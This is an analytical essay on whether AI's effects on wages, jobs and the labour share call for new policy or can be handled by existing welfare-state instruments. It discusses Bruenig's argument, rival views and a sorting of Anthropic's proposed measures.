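# Whether the distributive effects of AI need new policy or can be handled by existing welfare-state instruments

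## The question and the instruments it concerns

Artificial intelligence (AI), software that does tasks that used to require human thought, may change who earns what. Employers may need fewer people, some wages may fall, and more of a country's income may go to those who own companies. These are distributive effects, meaning changes in who receives income, wealth and consumption rather than in what an economy produces or how people live. A copywriter who loses a salary to a chatbot suffers a distributive harm, while a student who stops learning because a chatbot writes the essays suffers a different kind of harm.

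For more than a century, governments have used the taxes, social insurance, cash benefits and public services that make up the welfare state to secure incomes and narrow inequality. The question is whether these tools, expanded where they are too small, can handle AI's effects on incomes, or whether AI requires new policy. The American policy analyst Matt Bruenig (2026) argues in *AI could destroy the labor market* that familiar social democratic policy will be enough, and that the appetite for new policy is a sign of poor policymaking (the policy-environment critique). Others expect a change too large, too fast or too lasting for the existing tools, or fear the politics that would come with it.

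### How a market economy pays people

In a market economy, people earn wages by working, and they earn profit, interest, rent and capital gains by owning capital that goes into production, such as land, machinery or shares in a company. Economists call both kinds of payment "factor income" and call the part of national income that goes to work the "labour share".

Many people neither work nor own much capital, so they get nothing directly from this system. *The simple math of poverty* (2025), from Bruenig's think tank, the People's Policy Project, reports that about 48 percent of Americans do not work in a given year. Children and old people make up nearly three-quarters of these nonworkers, and disabled people and students bring the figure to 86 percent. The think tank's earlier *the best way to eradicate poverty welfare not jobs* (2018) put carers at 7.8 percent of nonworkers, which leaves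 only about 6 percent for the unemployed and everybody else. Some pensioners live partly on their savings, but ownership of capital is so concentrated at the top that it provides little income to most nonworkers.

Families share wages, but workers and nonworkers are unevenly spread across families. About 40 percent of Americans live in families where fewer than half the members work, and 16 percent live in families where nobody does.

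A welfare state mostly pays people whom the market does not pay. Old people get pensions, parents get child benefit, disabled people get disability benefit, and the unemployed make up a fairly small share of recipients. A worker who loses a job to AI joins a population that the state already supports. How well the state can support these workers depends on how many there are, because taxes on wages fund much of that support, and each person who stops earning both reduces revenue and adds to spending.

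Losing a job is routine. The People's Policy Project estimated in 2023 that Americans go from having a job one month to being unemployed the next about 20 million times in a typical year. Only some of these events are displacement, in which a worker loses a job because the employer no longer needs the work they did. The count also includes people who quit and people whose seasonal work ended.

### What each instrument acts on

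*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) covers most of the instruments available to an American government. These instruments differ mainly in the point at which they take effect.

Progressive taxes apply to income after the market has paid it, and take a larger share from people with higher incomes. According to official estimates cited by Dynan and colleagues, American households paid an average of 20.6 percent of their income in federal tax in 2022, while households in the top fifth paid 25.9 percent. If AI raises the highest incomes, such a system collects more revenue without any new law. It collects less when the gains arrive as capital income, which American law taxes more lightly than wages. Taxes also don't replace lost wages themselves, though they fund the instruments that do.

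Unemployment insurance replaces part of a lost wage for a limited time. In the United States the states run it, and a laid-off worker generally gets about half the old wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. The office that pays the benefit does not have to find out whether software, imports or a recession led to the layoff. That makes it a general instrument, meaning a tax or benefit that applies whatever caused the loss or gain. But it excludes many gig workers, and it stops when a worker takes a new job, no matter how little that job pays.

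Wage insurance temporarily pays workers part of the gap between their old wage and a lower wage in a new job. The United States offered it through Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), a programme begun in 1962 for workers who lost jobs because of international trade. Workers aged 50 and over could receive half the gap for up to two years, so someone who went from $44,000 a year to $36,000 would have received $4,000 a year. Because workers receive the money only once they are back at work, it encourages them to take a job instead of waiting for a better one. Congress let the programme lapse, and workers who lost their jobs after June 2022 cannot claim.

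Retraining targets a person's future earnings. TAA paid for up to three years of it, which was unusual for the United States. As a share of GDP, the country spends less than a fifth of the advanced-economy average on training and employment services.

Universal benefits and services go to everyone in a broad category, whatever their income. Examples include American public schools and Norway's child benefit. They make a family's living standard depend less on a job. Suppose a family gets a third of what it consumes from the state and the rest from one wage. Leaving taxes aside, a 30 percent cut in that wage lowers its consumption by 20 percent. The People's Policy Project makes the same point about the Nordic countries, where the gap between high and low wages is also narrow, so moving to a worse job means a smaller pay cut.

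Universal basic income (UBI) is the broadest form of the idea, a regular cash payment to everyone, whatever their work or income. Covering everyone makes it expensive. Dynan and colleagues calculate that giving each American $15,000 a year, slightly less than the poverty line for a single person, would cost over $5 trillion, nearly as much as the federal government now spends on everything except defence and interest.

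Public ownership acts earliest, by changing who owns the capital that earns the income. A public wealth fund is a government-owned portfolio of shares and other assets whose returns belong to the public. Alaska's fund pays each resident a yearly dividend, while the returns from Norway's far larger fund go into general government revenue. A tax on company profits already gives the state something like a silent share in every company, as Dynan and colleagues observe, so taxing profits and owning shares are more alike than they seem. They differ partly in durability, because a narrow majority in Congress can cut a tax rate, whereas giving up shares would meet larger political and legal obstacles.

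### Four meanings of "new policy"

People who say that AI needs new policy can mean different things, and some of the disagreement comes from not saying which. They may mean an expansion of a programme their country already has, or an import, which is a general programme that another country has and theirs lacks. Or they may mean a policy specific to AI. This could be an AI-only benefit, open only to people harmed by AI, or an AI-only levy, a tax or public stake that applies only to AI.

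The US Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) presents draft bills by Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, that contain something of each. Higher minimum standards for unemployment insurance are an expansion. A jobseeker's allowance for people whom that insurance misses is an import, since Britain introduced a benefit of the same name in 1996. "Transition Wages" for workers displaced by AI are an AI-only benefit. An excise tax on data centres comes close to an AI-only levy, although data centres also do much work unrelated to AI. Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, describes Transition Wages more broadly, as help for people displaced by technological change, which would cover many more people.

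Expansions and imports are both general instruments. The term "AI-specific policy" refers to AI-only benefits and levies. Showing that American unemployment insurance is inadequate therefore makes a case for an expansion, and Bruenig would agree with it.

Where a proposal falls depends on the country as well as on the design. Norway stands in for the Nordic countries here.

| Instrument | United States | Norway |
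| --- | --- | --- |
| Wage insurance | Expansion of a small, lapsed programme if every laid-off worker can claim; AI-only benefit if only those displaced by AI can | New, with the lapsed American scheme as a small model to import |
| UBI | New; Alaska's dividend is a small version in one state | New, though child benefit and a guaranteed minimum pension already cover the young and the old |
| Public wealth fund | Import from Norway; AI-only levy if only AI companies hand over shares | Expansion of the existing fund |

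UBI fits this scheme badly. It is as general as a benefit can be, but no country can copy it from another, because none pays its whole population enough to live on. Wage insurance has nearly the same problem, since in 2023 the People's Policy Project knew of no country with a significant programme. The claim that the tools for AI's distributive effects already exist is therefore better supported for unemployment insurance and pensions than for UBI and wage insurance.

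The public wealth fund has a complication of its own. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, as Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, would make three AI companies (OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI) pay a single tax of 50 percent, and the public would come to hold shares in them. That is plainly an AI-only levy. But Norway and Alaska built their funds on oil money. The standard examples of general public ownership got their capital from a single industry, so an AI-only source of money does not by itself make a fund an exotic idea. (The oil lay in public ground, which is a real difference.)

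### How AI could change who gets what

AI could shift incomes through four channels, and they need not come together.

Job loss is the obvious distributive effect of AI. The harm often lasts because displaced workers take lower-paying jobs or never find another one. Dynan and colleagues cite research by James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross, who found that ten years after mechanical switches replaced American telephone operators, the operators tended to be in lower-paying occupations or to have stopped working.

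Wages can also change while everyone stays employed. The Economic Security Project's *Ideas for Shared Economic Prosperity in the AI Transition* cites a study by José Azar, Mireia Gine and Javier Sanz-Espín, who found that the arrival of ChatGPT lowered average wages by 4.5 percent at firms that can substitute AI for labour, relative to firms that cannot. Such changes could raise or lower inequality. If AI replaces highly skilled people more easily than others, it narrows the gap between their pay and everyone else's. Unemployment insurance and wage insurance on the TAA model both require a layoff, so a worker whose pay falls in the same job gets nothing from either, and any help has to come through taxes and universal benefits.

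A lower labour share is a different problem, because it can occur without anyone's pay falling. Suppose an economy has an income of 100, of which 60 goes to wages. If AI raises total income to 120 and the whole gain goes to owners of capital, wages are still 60, but the labour share has dropped from 60 percent to 50. No worker has lost income that an insurance scheme could replace. Taxes on capital income and public ownership of capital are the instruments that address this change.

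Finally, some owners may gain more than others. A company with a model that no competitor can match may earn far more than it needs to stay in business. This surplus is economic rent, meaning pay or profit above what is needed to keep a worker or an asset in its present use. The rent goes to the company's shareholders, who may be few. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, whom Dynan and colleagues quote, say that private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent today, and that much AI wealth arises in such firms. Savers with ordinary funds of listed shares do not own shares in these private firms.

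### What each side has to establish

Those who think general instruments are enough have to show that such instruments respond to all these channels, and that a government could make them large enough while its revenue from wages was shrinking. They may fairly count programmes in other countries as existing ones, but a Norwegian fund does not help a laid-off clerk in Ohio, so for the United States they also have to explain how the missing parts would be built in time. The political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez (2026), in *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, agrees that the threat of technology displacing workers is old, and calls the American safety net for the jobless "especially stingy".

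A forecast of high unemployment is not enough to justify AI-specific policy. Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* repeats a warning from Dario Amodei, who leads the AI company Anthropic, that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent within five years. That would be a disaster, and it would also be a reason to expand unemployment insurance greatly. Monroe (2026), in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, argues that sweeping displacement would require other responses as well. That may well be right, but wage insurance, public jobs and UBI are such responses, and none of them has to be specific to AI.

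Advocates of AI-specific policy have to show either that AI has some effect that a general instrument could not address, however large it was, or that a narrower instrument would work better in practice, perhaps because it would raise money sooner or win more votes. The advantage then has to outweigh the difficulty of deciding which layoffs AI caused and which companies count as AI companies. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* lists eligibility rules and the need for Congress to renew the programme among the difficulties of a separate programme for AI job loss.

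Dynan and colleagues think that an ongoing, economy-wide shortfall of jobs or a dramatic shift of income toward capital would be "fundamentally new developments", whereas much else that AI might do would continue older trends at a faster pace. Existing instruments might not be enough for these two developments, but showing that they need a new kind of policy takes a further argument. Dynan and colleagues' own suggestions for a permanent shortage of jobs include lowering the pension age, which would adjust an existing instrument.

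## The argument that AI brings no new distributive problem

Matt Bruenig has argued twice that existing welfare-state instruments can handle the distributive effects of AI. The People's Policy Project published the first version in spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, and Jacobin, a socialist magazine, reprinted it as *The Solution to AI-Driven Job Displacement Is a Robust Welfare State*. The Argument, an online magazine, published the second in March 2026 and reissued it free of charge on 7 September as *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*.

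In 2023 Bruenig recommended cash benefits, help with finding work, retraining and possibly wage insurance for people who lose their jobs, along with the narrow pay gaps and universal benefits of the Nordic countries. He complained that the same debate starts again whenever many workers may have to change jobs at the same time, whether because of a new technology, the end of fossil fuels or a switch to public health insurance. By 2026 he also addressed the profits of AI companies, and had added taxes and public ownership to his remedies.

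### How the argument runs

Bruenig does not number the steps, but they come in this order:

1. A capitalist economy distributes income by paying people for their work and for the capital they own.
2. AI changes the distribution of income only by changing those payments.
3. Taxes, benefits and public ownership act on people's incomes, whatever made those incomes rise or fall.
4. So the existing instruments are enough to deal with AI's distributive effects.

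Hardly anyone disputes the starting point. A contributor to Boston Review, replying to the economist Daron Acemoglu, also describes the labour market as the main way of sharing out income. On that view unequal pay means that some workers get far more than others, and technological unemployment is "simply a more extreme version of that same story", in which some get nothing. (The same contributor adds that AI's challenges are political as well as economic.)

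Bruenig goes through the common worries about AI to show that it works only through these payments. Someone who loses a job loses labour income until the next job. Differences in pay are also differences in labour income, and he thinks AI might reduce them, because cheap machine intelligence could lower the premium on highly paid mental work. His later *Three More Thoughts on AI* (August 2026) draws a comparison with physical strength, which lost much of its economic value once machines did the lifting. The remaining worry is that a few AI companies will absorb a large part of national income. Bruenig finds that implausible because competing models hold prices down, but if it did happen, the result would be concentrated capital income, and governments can tax such income or own the capital that produces it.

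The argument leaves out prices, which also affect living standards. If AI makes legal advice nearly free but leaves rents unchanged, a family that spends half its income on rent gains less than a family with the same pay that owns its home and hires lawyers. A government can respond by raising housing benefit, so the omission only slightly weakens the conclusion.

The most persuasive part of the case is the claim that the instruments work whatever the cause. A profits tax takes the same share of an extra million dollars in profit whether a company sells language models or running shoes. But Bruenig's list of established tools also includes targeted corporate taxes against excessive accumulation "in specific industries". A tax on AI companies alone would fit that description, so he could support one while still rejecting the belief that AI requires new ideas.

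The conclusion that existing welfare-state instruments are enough needs further support, because a benefit that responds to every kind of income loss may still be unable to cover large losses.

### Why Bruenig sets some harms aside

Bruenig's 2026 essay is only about distribution, which he separates from what he calls the direct effects of AI on production, education and leisure, such as chatbots that help pupils cheat or artificial companions that replace friends. He thinks governments can't know in advance how to respond to these effects, partly because nobody can predict them well and partly because each will probably need its own remedy.

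The split exists because money can replace lost income whatever caused the loss. A payment of $2,000 a month would help someone who lost that much to software and someone who lost it to a factory closure. A lonely adult and a pupil who has stopped learning share no comparable need, and measures that would help one would probably do nothing for the other.

Some effects of AI are both direct and distributive. In August Bruenig himself predicted that curious people would use AI as a tutor and learn more, while people who have to be pushed into learning would use it as a substitute and learn less. That direct effect on education could become a difference in wages some years later. Progressive taxes would narrow the pay gap but not the gap in learning, so a government that relied on them alone would be compensating the same people every year for something it might have prevented at school.

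### Twenty million job losses or sixty million

To show that job loss is ordinary, the 2023 essay cites about 20 million events a year and the 2026 essay cites over 60 million. Since American job loss did not triple in three years, the likeliest explanation for the gap is that the 2026 essay uses a broader definition, though Bruenig does not spell this out. The 2023 figure counts only moves into unemployment, and official statistics generally count jobless people as unemployed only if they are looking for work. The 2026 essay counts moves from employment to "joblessness", which can also cover people who leave a job and don't look for another, such as new pensioners, students going back to college and parents of newborn children.

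The larger number is therefore the weaker evidence, because many of the additional people chose to stop working. Students who leave summer jobs in September, for example, do not need a safety net in the way that laid-off accountants do.

Both numbers also measure how many people leave work in a year, but the cost of supporting them depends on how many are out of work at any one time. Suppose 20 million people a year become unemployed and each takes four months to find a job. About 6.7 million are then unemployed on a typical day. If AI left the yearly number unchanged but made the search last eight months, about 13.3 million would be, and the benefit bill would double. So Bruenig is right that losing a job is common, but the figures can't show that finding the next one will stay as easy as it has been.

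### From the same problem to the same remedy

An AI shock could be of a familiar kind but still differ from earlier ones in size, speed, duration or the number of people it affects at once. Each of these differences strains existing instruments in a different way.

A larger number of claimants is mostly a problem of money and administration. The rules of unemployment insurance stay the same however many people claim it, but the office has to process every claim. The economist Martha Gimbel, who also favours general instruments, recalls in The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* (December 2025) that the American system "sagged" under COVID-19, when some people waited months for their money. She concludes that the United States should repair the system before needing it again. This supports expanding the existing system and doesn't contradict Bruenig's argument.

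Speed matters because slow change gives people time to avoid the harm. Gimbel points out that automation hurt telephone operators who were already working, while later generations went into other occupations. A faster change would leave newcomers less time to choose other work. *Society must address inevitable shift to AI-driven labor through comprehensive policy reform* (2026), from the Ford School at her university, reports a similar concern from the economist Betsey Stevenson, who thinks policy intervention will be needed as entry-level jobs disappear faster than society can train people for other work.

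A legislature can raise a tax rate in its next budget, but a sovereign wealth fund takes much longer to build. Norway founded its oil fund in 1990, and it is now worth well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 for each citizen, according to Prospect. A country that opens such a fund in the year of layoffs from AI will have very little to pay out, unless it starts with a large transfer of existing shares.

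Stevenson, in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, uses the "Engels pause" to warn that workers may have to wait a long time for the market to share the gains from AI. From roughly 1760 to 1840, British output per head rose, but labour's share fell and real wages barely moved. A typical worker born at the start of the period had finished working before the new machines brought workers any benefit. The pause is weaker evidence against Bruenig, because Britain then lacked the instruments he recommends, such as unemployment insurance, a state pension and child benefit.

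Permanent job loss is a harder problem for unemployment insurance, which exists to support people between jobs. A commenter on Gimbel's essay considered what would happen if AI did every job more cheaply than a person could. With no jobs to find, the government would have to drop the time limit on benefits, and then the requirement to apply for work. Finally, it would have to drop the requirement of a previous job, or school-leavers would get nothing for life. Unemployment insurance could adapt in this way, but the result would be a different instrument, a universal basic income.

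However, other parts of the welfare state are already permanent, and pensions and many disability benefits last for decades. In an introductory note to the reissue of Bruenig's essay, its editor John Thomason observes that most Americans at any given time have no job and that the country already supports them, "however imperfectly". The analogy works for the design of benefits but less well for their funding, since a lasting fall in the demand for labour would leave fewer taxpayers with jobs.

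In *Three More Thoughts on AI*, Bruenig writes of the claim that AI and robots will make most human labour unnecessary, "I have no idea if this is true." The economists David Autor and Neil Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, doubt that AI will end scarcity in general, but they think it could end the scarcity of labour, which would challenge social organisation, income distribution and democratic stability. Transfers deal directly with income distribution. They may also help with social organisation and democratic stability, but Bruenig's four steps do not show that they would.

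### When everyone claims at once

An insurance pool works because most members are unaffected when one of them has bad luck. Suppose 100 workers each earn 1 and insure one another for half their wage. If 4 lose their jobs, the other 96 have to raise 2, or about 2 percent of their pay. If 20 lose their jobs, the other 80 have to raise 10, or 12.5 percent of their pay. If 50 lose their jobs, the other 50 have to contribute half their pay, which leaves them with the same income as those without work.

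If a share *u* of members is out of work and the benefit replaces a share *b* of the wage, those at work must contribute *b* × *u* / (1 − *u*) of their pay. The contribution rate rises faster than the number of claimants, because each job loss adds a claimant and removes a contributor.

Welfare states handle individual and shared risks differently. When a bakery closes, only its staff lose their jobs, and paying their benefits costs the insurance pool little. A recession puts many people out of work at once, so governments borrow to pay benefits and recover the money when people return to work. If AI permanently lowered the value of human labour, the risk would also be shared, but there would be no recovery from which to repay the borrowing.

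A larger pool can solve the problem if it includes people who gain when workers lose. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications* argues that everyone would share in the benefits of technological progress if they could all buy insurance before knowing which innovations would arrive. Someone who later owned a successful AI company would have signed a contract to pay someone who later lost their job as a translator. No such insurance market exists, so governments have to redistribute if progress is to leave nobody worse off. A tax on profits that funds welfare benefits does roughly what the missing contract would have done, and it brings the owners of capital into the pool.

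### How much a richer economy would have to transfer

Unlike a recession, AI should raise output. If a recession cuts output from 100 to 90, some people must end up with less, however the government divides it. When output grows, the government can in principle compensate every loser and still leave the winners richer than before. Bruenig therefore argues that productive technologies make the known solutions "easier to implement, not harder".

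AI might even reduce two obstacles to a generous welfare state. The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* identifies these as real scarcity, made worse by ageing populations, and the fear that high taxes and benefits discourage work. Higher productivity would ease the scarcity, and if an economy needs less human labour, it loses less when benefits lead people to work fewer hours.

In a simple example, an economy produces 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners of capital 40. AI then raises output to 135, while wages either stay at 60 or fall to 10. In either case, the government taxes capital income to restore labour's 60 percent share, which is now 81.

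| | Before AI | Wages hold | Wages collapse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output | 100 | 135 | 135 |
| Wages | 60 | 60 | 10 |
| Capital income | 40 | 75 | 125 |
| Transfer that restores the 60 percent share | 0 | 21 | 71 |
| Transfer as a share of capital income | 0 | 28% | 57% |
| What owners keep | 40 | 54 | 54 |

Even after a 57 percent tax on all capital income, the owners keep 54, which is 35 percent more than they had before AI. They keep the same amount in both versions because the government divides the same output in the same proportions. The collapse in wages changes only how much of the money has to reach households through the government.

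With *s* for labour's old share, *Y* for output and *W* for wages, the required rate is (*sY* − *W*) / (*Y* − *W*). The rate peaks at *s*, or 60 percent, if wages fall to zero. A government that only wanted to restore the old wage total of 60 would need no transfer where wages hold and a transfer of 50, or 40 percent of capital income, where they collapse.

So the sums can work even in a drastic case, and to that extent they support Bruenig. But they rest on a lot of assumptions, starting with the growth itself. An increase from 100 to 135 is about what an economy achieves in ten years at 3 percent a year. The economist Dean Baker, a sceptic about an AI boom, writes in *Dealing With the AI Productivity Boom* (2026) that American productivity grew at roughly that pace from 1947 to 1973. Baker would find it "very impressive" if AI matched that pace over the next decade. If AI cut wages to 10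 while output stayed at 100, restoring the old share would mean taxing away 50 of the owners' 90, which would leave workers with 60 and owners with 40, as before.

The rates in the table also leave out taxes for other public spending. Suppose owners pay a quarter of what they keep towards schools, defence and existing pensions. They would then pay 46 percent of capital income in total if wages hold and 68 percent if wages collapse. At such rates some owners might invest less or move profits abroad, leaving less than 135 to divide. Governments would also have to manage the changeover. Slow Boring's *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously* warns that labour-market shocks will destabilise the tax base, even though higher productivity could, in the abstract, help to finance the state.

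The wage total also doesn't show how wages are distributed among workers. Suppose the original wages of 60 went to sixty workers who earned 1 each, and that afterwards fifty of them earn 1.2 and ten earn nothing. The total is still 60, so the "wages hold" column does not change, although one worker in six has lost all their wages. A transfer of 21 shared equally would give most of the money to people whose wages had just risen. To help the workers who lost their wages, the government needs unemployment benefits or another rule that identifies them, because the labour share does not.

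The example also puts the owners and the workers in the same country. A government whose citizens lose call-centre jobs to software from California may be unable to tax most of the resulting profit. Autor and Thompson propose ways for affluent countries to hedge against a fall in the value of human expertise, but "unfortunately not all countries" can use them. These international differences seriously limit Bruenig's case, which he makes for advanced economies.

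The table does not count what a job provides besides pay, so a worker with a wage of 1 and a jobless person with a transfer of 1 look identical in it. Gene Sperling, a veteran of Bill Clinton's 1992 campaign, thinks they are in very different positions and argues for full employment as the goal. In *On AI* (2026), he objects that advocates of UBI offered it as a way to accept permanently higher joblessness instead of counteracting it.

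The evidence is mixed on whether people need a job to find meaning in life. Stevenson reports that people in poor countries are more likely than people in rich ones to say that their lives have purpose, but the difference disappears once researchers account for religion. In Japanese data, volunteering and community life matter much more than income for a sense that life is worth living, and research on retirement finds that lower-income workers gain a sense of purpose when they stop work. These findings count against the idea that people can find meaning only in a job. But people expect to retire at a certain age, along with their friends, and a 35-year-old whose profession has vanished may respond quite differently to losing work.

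Bruenig says society could create "essentially fake jobs" for people who want work for its own sake, much as some people now play trucking simulators to relax. But he fears that voters who enjoy such jobs will require everyone else to do them in order to receive an income.

### Other reasons for relying on known tools

Gimbel also recommends general instruments, but her reason is that nobody knows what AI's distributive effects will be, whereas Bruenig's is that they are of a known kind. She points out that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, suggested a decade ago that nobody should train as a radiologist any more, but that radiology jobs are now more popular than ever. A government that had created subsidies for radiologists would have wasted its money. If it now decided to help early-career workers, it might find that mid-career workers were the ones in trouble. She therefore says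 that America doesn't need "Trade Adjustment Assistance for coders". Noahpinion's *Democratic economic policy in the age of AI* applies the same reasoning more broadly and argues that economic policy in general should be robust to uncertainty about jobs, growth and the distribution of income.

If forecasts could identify exactly which occupations AI was about to eliminate, much of Gimbel's argument would no longer hold, but Bruenig's would be unaffected. Gimbel's radiologist example is also mainly an argument against choosing in advance who receives public money. A benefit that people claim after losing their jobs to AI requires no forecast, although somebody has to establish that AI was the cause.

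Gimbel also proposes less than Bruenig does. She prefers unemployment insurance to a UBI, which would need a huge budget and new administrative systems. Because she writes about the labour market, she offers no remedy for a shift of income towards capital. If the owners of AI companies became far richer while everyone kept a job at the old wage, the stronger unemployment insurance she recommends would not redistribute any of their gains.

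Baker agrees that there is no new problem and gives most of the credit for past success to unions, which covered about a third of private-sector workers in the 1950s. The Economic Policy Institute also rejects the view that technology by itself explains rising wage inequality, and holds that new jobs can more than replace lost ones if the government keeps total spending in the economy high enough. Both would act on wages before taxes and benefits apply. Bruenig includes this approach among three responses to inequality in an October 2025 passage quoted by the blog Interfluidity: compressing wages through collective bargaining, redistributing capital's share, and paying people who don't work. But collective bargaining depends on employers needing workers, so the post-war record is a better guide to an AI boom that leaves plenty of work than to one that does not.

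Stevenson differs most from Bruenig, though she shares much of his optimism. In her 2025 essay for the Digitalist Papers, a Stanford University series on AI, she concludes that people have nothing to fear from transformative AI, provided that governments get policy right. AI will improve people's lives, she writes, only if society can "preserve a fair and stable distribution of income" while the returns to human labour and skill may be falling. She stresses this condition, whereas Bruenig reassures readers that the right policy exists.

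Stevenson bases part of her case on research on happiness. She reports that life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, so equal percentage gains in income go with equal gains in satisfaction. An extra $1,000 would then raise satisfaction about five times as much for someone on $20,000 a year as for someone on $100,000. Redistribution would therefore raise average well-being even if AI had harmed nobody, so her case does not depend on how many people AI displaces.

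Stevenson proposes a "digital dividend". As the Ford School reports, governments would tax the use of data and the economic rents of highly profitable digital and AI firms, and return the money to people as a regular payment, like Alaska's oil dividend. She would also lower taxes on human workers and raise them on capital investments such as AI. The tax on AI firms' rents is close to an AI-only levy, and Bruenig could accept it as one of his targeted corporate taxes. But Stevenson also argues, as he does not, that the public has a claim on the proceeds, because people supplied the data on which AI relies and public investment over centuries helped to build the rest. If she is right, people would be owed the dividend even in a country whose existing taxes and benefits already handled AI's distributive effects well.

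## What the policies proposed for AI contain

Economists, think tanks and AI companies proposed dozens of measures in response to AI in 2025 and 2026, including Stevenson's digital dividend. Most of the eligibility rules do not mention AI, even though nearly all the plans' titles do, and people could claim most of the proposed benefits after losing a job to imports or a recession. The measures that depend on AI are mainly taxes and ownership schemes. Anthropic, the only AI company with a full programme among the plans compared here, reserves most of its AI-dependent measures for the worst case.

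### Anthropic's three levels of unemployment

In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) published an Economic Policy Framework for the United States, which matches policies to three levels of unemployment: about 5 percent, about 10 percent, and a rate above any historical peak.

The main proposal for the first level is to extend the investment accounts that the federal government has begun to open for children at birth. Anthropic would offer them to young adults entering work, then to workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, and eventually to everyone of working age. Holders could spend the money on retraining or on moving for a job. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the accounts can currently hold only index funds. The company would let them hold shares in AI companies too. Anthropic concedes that the accounts would not cushion job losses that come soon. A deposit of $1,000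 that earns 7 percent a year grows to about $3,400 in eighteen years but only about $1,225 in three.

The other policies in the first level are more conventional. They include wage insurance, grants for training linked to particular employers, better job-matching services, and federal money for states that make it easier to enter licensed occupations. Companies that adopt AI could earn tax credits by moving workers into new roles instead of dismissing them.

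At 10 percent, the priority is unemployment insurance. A programme from 1970 already lengthens the benefit in states with high unemployment, but it often starts late, and Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. Anthropic would make the extension automatic and uniform across states. It would also add monthly payments for people who have used up their insurance or searched for a first job without success, and special help for workers in industries where AI is displacing many people.

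At the third level, Anthropic would continue these benefits for longer and let them converge on a common minimum. A former lawyer and a former cashier might at first receive different amounts because they had earned different wages, but Anthropic thinks the difference becomes hard to defend once joblessness lasts for years. The government would also need new revenue. Anthropic lists possible sources, from a higher capital gains tax to levies on AI use, without yet advocating any of them.

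The unemployment rate rises with job loss from any cause. American unemployment reached 10 percent in October 2009 for reasons unrelated to AI, and automatic extensions of unemployment insurance would have been just as useful then. Anthropic does think they should be paid for differently depending on the shock, with borrowing suited only to a temporary one.

The unemployment rate is also a poor guide to a shift of income from workers to owners. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, models an extreme case in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and the labour share falls from 60 to 45 percent. If cognitive workers made up half the workforce and unemployment among other workers were 5 percent, the overall rate would be about 12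 percent. That is roughly half the peak of the Great Depression, so a government that watched only unemployment would not reach Anthropic's third level, which contains the new taxes, even though more than half of national income was going to owners. Anthropic also tells governments to watch the labour share, but sets no threshold for it.

### Sorting Anthropic's measures

The framework contains 17 separate measures, not counting better statistics, a government unit to track AI's effects, and possible rules on the pace of displacement. The table sorts them by the meanings of "new policy" set out earlier and lists each at the level where it first appears.

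| Unemployment | Expansion | Import | AI-specific | Hard to place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 5% | Capital accounts; wage insurance; training grants; job matching; easier licensing | | Tax credits for keeping workers when adopting AI | |
| About 10% | Unemployment insurance | Monthly relief for people without insurance | Help for industries that AI disrupts | |
| Above past peaks | Higher capital gains tax; more public spending on jobs such as care and teaching | Broad consumption tax | Levies on AI use; AI wealth fund; workers' shares in AI companies | Universal basic income; digital dividend |
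| Total | 8 | 2 | 5 | 2 |

Ten of the 17 measures are expansions or imports. Five are AI-specific, and their share rises from one in six at the first level to three in eight at the third. The other two are hard to place, UBI for the reason given earlier and the digital dividend because search engines and online shops would pay for it along with AI companies.

The capital accounts are the most debatable entry. They count as an expansion because they already exist and would eventually cover all working-age adults, but AI-exposed workers would join early and the accounts could hold AI shares. Counting both the accounts and the digital dividend as AI-specific would bring the AI-specific total to seven. The count also gives a change in licensing rules the same weight as a UBI costing trillions of dollars, so it reflects the origin of the ideas better than the distribution of spending.

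Anthropic's earlier list, *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), has a similar mix. It presents nine ideas from outside experts, which the company did not necessarily endorse. Three would expand existing policy by subsidising trainees, improving the tax treatment of training and closing loopholes in business taxes. Two resemble taxes used in other countries: a value-added tax, which every OECD member except the United States has, and, more loosely, a low annual tax on business wealth, since Swiss cantons already tax companies' capital. Three are specific to AI: adjustment assistance for people displaced by automation, taxes on computing or AI output, and a public fund with stakes in AI. The ninth, faster permits for data centres and power lines, does not redistribute income.

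### Insurance for lost jobs

Many of the plans from outside the AI companies start with unemployment insurance. The Economic Policy Institute wants to reduce the harm of losing a job "for any reason". In 2024, its *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI* took much the same view, recommending stronger social insurance to ease any job transition related to AI. The paper also said that such insurance lets workers leave bad jobs, a benefit even in a year without layoffs.

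Monroe, writing for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a think tank, proposes making unemployment insurance last longer, replace more of a worker's previous wage and cover more people. The Center's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation caused by artificial intelligence* argues that uncertainty about the speed and size of job losses does not justify waiting. Gimbel, in The Argument, cites the same uncertainty as a reason to prefer general instruments to targeted ones.

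Under Hertel-Fernandez's proposal for "Solidarity Insurance", workers could choose between the state's unemployment fund and one run by a union or another certified worker organisation, which would pay benefits, help with the job search and arrange retraining. Payroll contributions from employers and workers would finance the funds, along with federal subsidies, and a fund could charge more for additional services. None of these rules depends on AI. The core of the proposal comes from the Ghent system, under which unions in Sweden, Denmark and Finland have long run unemployment funds.

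A union fund might cover many people in the same line of work, so AI could put a large share of its members out of work at once. Hertel-Fernandez would have the state give each fund enough money to cover its benefits, which leaves most of that risk with the state. The scheme would also give unions a new way to recruit members, which Hertel-Fernandez presents as a purpose of the plan because stronger unions could influence how employers introduce AI. People who think unions already have too much power would need a different reason to support it.

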